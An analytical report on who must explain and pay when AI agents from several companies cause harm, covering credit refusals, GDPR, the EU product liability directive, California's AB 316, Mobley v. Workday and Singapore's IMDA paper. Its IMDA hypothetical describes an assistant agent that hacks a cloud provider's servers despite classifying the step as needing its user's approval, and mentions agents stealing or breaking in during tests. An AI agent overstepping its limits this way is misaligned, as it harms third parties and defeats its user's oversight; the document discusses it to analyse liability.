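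For points-based scorecards, the commentary accepts the simple method of finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. This gives the same ranking as Shapley values measured against the average applicant, so it suits systems that average scorecards better than systems that take a vote.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that these circulars are still in effect before citing them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models.

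The two legal systems differ most over scores from outside agencies. When an American lender refuses credit because of a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. After the SCHUFA ruling, a European applicant may be able to demand an explanation from the agency, because the law treats the agency as having made a decision.

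### How much must the bank say about the components?

None of these laws expressly requires an account of how the components interacted. But if the interaction produced the refusal, the bank may have to describe it to give true and usable reasons. The table applies the CJEU's standard to four situations in the loan system.

| What happened | What the bank should tell the applicant | How it can find out |
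|---|---|---|
| The reading agent misread the payslip | The income it recorded and the income that would have changed the vote | Stored summary and a rerun of the vote |
| One component left a freelancer's income blank and the next treated the blank as zero | It had no income figure for her and counted her income as zero | Rerun with the field filled in |
| Two models refused on different grounds | Both grounds, and that removing either would have changed the result | Each model's findings and the voting rule |
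| The router chose a different model because of foreign income | That her foreign income mattered, if the usual models would have approved her | Reruns through both routes |

The freelancer needs to know about the interaction because neither company's own account would include it. The reading company could say that it had recorded no income, and the scoring company could say that it had scored a low income. Only the combined account gives her something to contest. For the misread payslip, she needs to know only the figure and its effect, not which agent wrote it.

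The bank needs stored records or reruns to give any of the four answers, but it doesn't need to understand the inside of a neural network. It could not rely on an agent's own account of its reasons, because that account might not describe the procedure "actually applied". If a component's outputs vary between reruns, the bank would have to tell her how often the change made a difference.

Górski objects that even accurate technical explanations leave out what people most need. A lender might tell a 55-year-old man that his age contributed 40 per cent to the refusal, or that it would have approved someone aged 50. He would still not know whether the lender was entitled to count his age against him. Górski therefore wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification for the decision.

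He is right that the applicant needs a justification to judge whether a refusal was lawful. But the bank could write one afterwards, using a respectable reason that played no part in the vote. The applicant is better protected if the bank has to give the real reasons first and then defend them. In her case the defence would fail, because the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on accurate information about their income, and the bank used an inaccurate figure of £2,400.

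## Who must pay when components from several companies cause harm?

An accurate explanation can show the applicant that the bank was wrong to refuse her, but it does not compensate her if she then had to take a more expensive loan elsewhere. Her best claim is probably against the bank. If a similar mistake had injured her, new EU rules would let her claim the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible.

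### Contract, negligence, agency and product liability

Contract law helps the bank more than the applicant. The bank can sue the reading company for breaking a promise of accurate summaries, but the applicant has no contract with that company. Contracts also tend to shift risk to whoever has the least bargaining power. IMDA's working group worried that every company in a chain would disclaim responsibility for unexpected behaviour, leaving the end user with all of it. Some laws, including Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, limit such disclaimers.

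A negligence claim does not require a contract, but the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her loss, and that the loss was not too remote. A loss is too remote if nobody could reasonably have foreseen harm of that type. The applicant would struggle to establish a duty because the reading company never dealt with her and courts, in England for example, are reluctant to find a duty when the only harm is lost money.

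The unpredictability of AI agents is less of an obstacle to liability than it might seem, because generally only the type of harm must be foreseeable, not how it came about. In one of IMDA's examples, a company might not foresee that its trading agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it could foresee that the agent might lose people money. Similarly, the reading company need not have foreseen this particular blurred 3. IMDA accepts that the type of harm can be hard to separate from how it came about, and that a general-purpose agent might one day cause a type of harm nobody had foreseen.

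Under agency law, a person or company (the principal) is responsible for what another (the agent) does on its behalf and within its authority. The company that supplies an AI agent can be an agent in this legal sense, but the AI agent itself cannot. If the bank had delegated its lending decisions to the scoring company, the bank might be responsible for those decisions as its own. But many suppliers are independent contractors rather than agents, and a customer is not usually liable for a contractor's negligence.

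Product liability is strict, so claimants do not have to prove carelessness, but countries differ on whether it covers software. Singapore's rules apply only in narrow cases, such as when consumer goods fail to meet specified safety standards, and IMDA's paper notes that they do not cover losses from AI.

### The company that deals with the public

A claimant usually first seeks compensation from the company she dealt with. The best-known AI case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts from a BBC report. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that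 is responsible for its own actions".

The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot. By the same reasoning, the bank could not excuse a false statement in its letter by blaming the reading agent. But the ruling is a limited guide because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt had also relied on false information that the airline gave him, whereas the loan applicant received a wrong decision, so she still needs a legal ground for claiming her loss.

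### When one of the companies cannot pay

Under joint and several liability, each company responsible for the same harm owes the victim the full damages. The victim can collect them from whichever company can pay, and that company can then seek contributions from the others.

Suppose the reading company also sells its agent to the maker of a hospital prescribing system. The agent misreads a dose in a scanned letter. A second company's dosing program fails to flag the dose as dangerous, and a patient suffers an injury that costs her €90,000. A court assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the reading company, 30 per cent to the dosing company and 20 per cent to the system maker. The reading company is insolvent and pays nothing.

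| | Each pays only its own share | Joint and several, solvent firms divide the shortfall | Joint and several, system maker bears the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading company (50%, insolvent) | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Dosing company (30%) | €27,000 | €54,000 | €27,000 |
| System maker (20%) | €18,000 | €36,000 | €63,000 |
| Patient receives | €45,000 | €90,000 | €90,000 |

If each company owes only its own share, the patient loses half her compensation. Under joint and several liability, she can claim all €90,000 from the system maker. National law then determines who bears the insolvent company's €45,000. If the two solvent companies divide it in proportion to their shares, the dosing company pays an extra €27,000 and the system maker an extra €18,000. If the system maker must bear all of it because it was the company she sued, it ends up paying 70 per cent of the total, although it was only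 20 per cent responsible.

The system maker chose its suppliers and could have checked whether they had insurance. The patient could do neither, which helps justify a result that may seem harsh on the maker. She still has to show that each company she sues contributed to the injury, and a court may need something like the NESS test if several causes were each enough to produce it.

Some places combine joint and separate liability. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

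### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes companies jointly and severally liable for harm from defective products, including software, so an injured person can claim full compensation from any liable company. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs earlier products, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

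The maker of the assembled product is liable for damage caused by any defect in it, including a defective component that the maker integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The component's maker is also liable if the component was defective and made the product defective. A component can be intangible, and can include a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a hospital that assembled its own prescribing system could not pass that role to its suppliers. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

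A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Among other things, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products that connect to it. The effect of connected products matters when a failure arises between components. For example, the reading agent might leave the allergy field blank when the handwriting is illegible, and the dosing program might treat a blank as "no allergies". Even if neither component is defective alone, the assembled system is unsafe, and its maker is liable. The component makers may also be liable if they should have foreseen the problem, though each has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the whole system or from the instructions the system's maker gave them.

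The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps her in four ways:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose this evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
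- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If proof remains excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one may help claimants more in Germany than in Ireland. German courts normally require the judge to be convinced, while Irish civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so showing that something is likely may be nearly enough in Ireland without the presumption.

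The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has. If the system maker never received the reading agent's logs, the patient may also have to sue the company that supplied the agent to get them.

The company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, and it can't pay her less because somebody else also contributed to the harm. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. An AI company would find the defence hard to use for ordinary misreadings, since AI agents are well known to make them. A manufacturer also can't argue that a defect appeared only after the sale if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

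The directive mostly leaves national law to decide how the companies divide the compensation between them, but it has one special rule for small software suppliers. If the dosing company in the earlier example was a small firm and the system maker had agreed in the contract not to claim from it, the system maker would bear the entire €90,000.

### Why an injury counts and a refused loan does not

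The directive compensates people only for losses that follow from certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property they use only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes

The refused loan causes none of these harms directly. The applicant can't claim for the wrong income figure as corrupted data because it is in a file that the bank uses for business. The patient can claim lost wages because they result from her injury, but the applicant's extra interest payments result only from the refusal, so she can't claim them. If the refusal made her clinically depressed, she could in theory claim for the illness, but she would have to show that the lending system was unsafe and not just inaccurate, which would be difficult.

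Other financial losses fall outside the directive too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The directive would not require the agent's seller to repay those customers. Companies cannot claim under the directive, because it protects only natural persons.

The directive leaves data-protection law intact, which gives the loan applicant a better claim. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial or other damage caused by a breach of the regulation. As the controller, the bank must keep personal data accurate. It can avoid paying only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A processor such as the reading company is liable only if it broke a GDPR duty on processors or acted outside the bank's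 lawful instructions. If both are responsible, she can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can then recover the other's share. She would still have to prove the breach and that she would have got the cheaper loan if the bank had used the right figure.

### National laws in December 2026

A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so a person's rights against them depend on where she lives. The EU gave member states until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of member states had published draft bills.

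*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported in October that the Bundestag had passed Germany's new product liability law. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the law covers apps, software and AI from 9 December. Austria is late. Its government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not yet put a bill before parliament when Januschewsky (2026) wrote *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December.

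A patient injured in Austria before the law passes might have to rely on the old rules. Austrian courts would have to read those rules in line with the directive as far as their wording allows, but they could not enforce the directive directly against a private company.

### When an integrator becomes the provider

The AI Act has its own rules on which company in a chain carries the main duties. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

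1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third situation could easily arise at the bank. The reading agent may be an ordinary document tool, but if the bank uses it to assess creditworthiness, the bank becomes its provider. If the scoring models' developer already sells them for credit scoring, the developer is their provider, and the bank takes over that role only if it rebrands or substantially modifies them. Either way, the bank is probably the provider of the combined system.

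The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and supply the information and technical access it needs. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system was not to become a high-risk one. A reading company could therefore owe the bank much less help by forbidding credit scoring in its terms. Article 25 starts to apply in December 2027, along with the rest of the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems.

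The AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives victims no right to damages, so a company does not have to compensate anyone merely because it becomes a provider. Being a provider can still affect who pays, because a provider that breaks one of the Act's safety requirements may face a presumption under the product liability directive that its product was defective. This applies if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

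### The dispute over a second directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have applied to claims based on fault, which in some countries can include claims for lost money. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The loan applicant would still have had to show fault under national law, but the rest of her claim would have been easier to prove.

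On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament argued about reviving these rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

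The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, lists Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss also belongs to the centre-right. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology work, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

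Kokalari's reply does not address compensation, because fining companies under a rulebook leaves their victims unpaid. The comparison with a phone charger is also weak, because the new product liability directive already covers AI that injures people. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. The directive applies to products on the market or in service, and it is doubtful whether that includes an agent that breaks into another party's system during a developer's internal test. The directive also excludes the financial losses and harm to businesses that such an agent is most likely to cause.

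### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* gives the enacted text.

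Those exceptions address an objection that the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce raised while the bill was before the Senate. The two groups feared that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, Senate amendments added the clause that preserves such evidence.

The law probably changes few outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. The law also doesn't change the plaintiff's burden of proof. In a Californian version of the loan case, the reading company couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it could still argue that the bank should have checked the payslips.

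When three companies' systems interact, AB 316 seems to deny the defence to all of them, because each developed, modified or used AI. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses the defence. Her objection would be stronger if it were about how to divide the damages, which the law does not settle.

Two Senate bills proposed in 2025 take opposite approaches to developers' liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, provided the developers published certain information about their models. When a combined system harms a patient, the RISE Act could leave the patient with a claim against the hospital or doctor but not against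 the company whose model made the mistake.

### Mobley v. Workday

In a closely watched American case on AI suppliers' liability, Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that screening tools from the software company Workday discriminated against them. Workday replies that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions.

In July 2024, the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, the judge found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains the court's reasoning that an employer can't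 escape liability by handing hiring to a third party, and that the third party can be liable independently.

In June 2026, the court went further on the claims under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that the court held that an agent in Workday's position is directly liable for its own conduct, so the applicants do not first have to prove that an employer broke the law. In July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that the court had also refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed claims under federal age-discrimination law.

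These rulings determined only which claims the applicants may pursue, not whether Workday discriminated. The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed a collective claim by people aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the court allowed it because Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy of using Workday's AI to screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

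On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that collective and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Two companies built the three tools at issue and trained them on different data, and each customer decides which tools to switch on and how to configure them. Workday says that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

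Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a tool and nearly 500 that had not. This proves little, because every unsuccessful applicant gets one or the other. The important question is whether the tools made these outcomes more common for older applicants, and Workday says the data contains no ages.

If Workday wins in March, the group claim will fail because the components and settings varied, and no one will have decided whether the tools discriminate. Each applicant could still sue alone, but few would find that worth the cost. The bank's rejected applicants could face the same problem in the United States if the router had sent their files to different models.

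### Singapore's comparison of fault and strict liability

IMDA's working group tested two kinds of liability on one invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from company Y and has told it to ask her before any high-impact action. She asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document that the cloud company Z stores. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers. This disrupts Z's business and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. According to its written reasoning, the agent classified the step as high-impact but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

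Under a fault-based rule, Z and its customers would have to prove negligence. The group saw problems at every stage:

- **Duty:** everyone could foresee some harm, but Y had no close relationship with Z, and a duty to Z might amount to a duty to the whole world.
- **Breach:** the browser tool worked properly, and Alice had included a sensible safeguard. The developer of the underlying model and company Y should have tested the agent and limited illegal actions, but nobody has settled how much testing is enough.
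- **Causation:** the behaviour may have come from the model's training, Y's design or Alice's request. The agent's written reasoning is doubtful evidence of which.
- **Remoteness:** a court might consider hacking too extreme a result of using an assistant for daily errands.

The group accepted that the hack might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care. In that case, Z and its customers would bear their own losses.

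Under a strict liability rule, victims could claim from any company in a defined group, which might include the model developer, without proving carelessness. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves, perhaps according to how much control each had. The law could also name one company to pay first. Victims would not have to argue about each company's share, but lawmakers would have to decide which companies belong in the group.

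Some members objected that companies would face open-ended losses, that users would become careless, and that careful companies would be treated like careless ones. However, a company whose safeguards work will have fewer accidents to pay for, and the division of costs can still reflect how careful each company was. The worry about users is more serious when the victim is a third party. If Y must pay for damage to Z, Alice has less reason to supervise her agent, unless Y can recover some of the money from her. The group discussed compromises, including capping the amount owed and limiting strict liability to high-risk uses.

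The EU's new directive imposes strict liability, but it would not help these victims either. Z cannot claim because it is a company. Its customers cannot claim because their data leaked but was not destroyed or corrupted, and their losses are purely financial. Strict liability would therefore compensate these victims only if it also covered these kinds of loss.

### Do agents chosen at run time break existing law?

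Srinivasan argues that the law fails when an AI agent chooses other companies' agents while it works, because no human picked the combination. She says that rules on product components assume somebody selected fixed parts, and that rules making employers and principals answer for others assume somebody authorised the specific act. She adds that joint liability requires evidence of what each company contributed, which most systems do not record.

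Most members of IMDA's group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases as courts adapted it, and that the greater problem was the cost and difficulty of proof. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which stricter rules might make liable, although the members did not speak for their employers. Some members disagreed and thought AI made proof harder than in any earlier kind of case.

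Courts have already ruled on transactions that no human chose. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, a technical fault led a trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades. It decided whether the seller had known of the mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That program followed fixed rules, and IMDA considers it an open question whether the same approach would work for an AI agent, which might do something its programmer never considered.

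Srinivasan's first two points seem weaker than her third. A company that lets its agent hire other agents has authorised the hiring, much as a builder does by letting a site manager choose subcontractors. The EU directive may already reflect this, since it holds a manufacturer responsible for components whose connection the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". A court could treat permission to choose agents as consent to the agents chosen, though none has yet ruled on this.

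Her third point is close to the majority's view in Singapore. If nobody logged which agents took part, the patient or loan applicant might never learn which company to sue. Joint and several liability would not help them against a company they can't identify. Better records would help, and so would one of the rules Srinivasan suggests, under which courts would presume that the developer of the agent that chose the others is primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

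Such a presumption would give the victim an identifiable defendant and make the company best placed to keep records responsible for tracing the others. It would need a limit where a business customer, such as the bank, had configured the agent to use certain suppliers, because the choice of suppliers would then be partly the customer's. It also would not settle who should pay when every company took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen that type of harm. IMDA's group left that question for further study.
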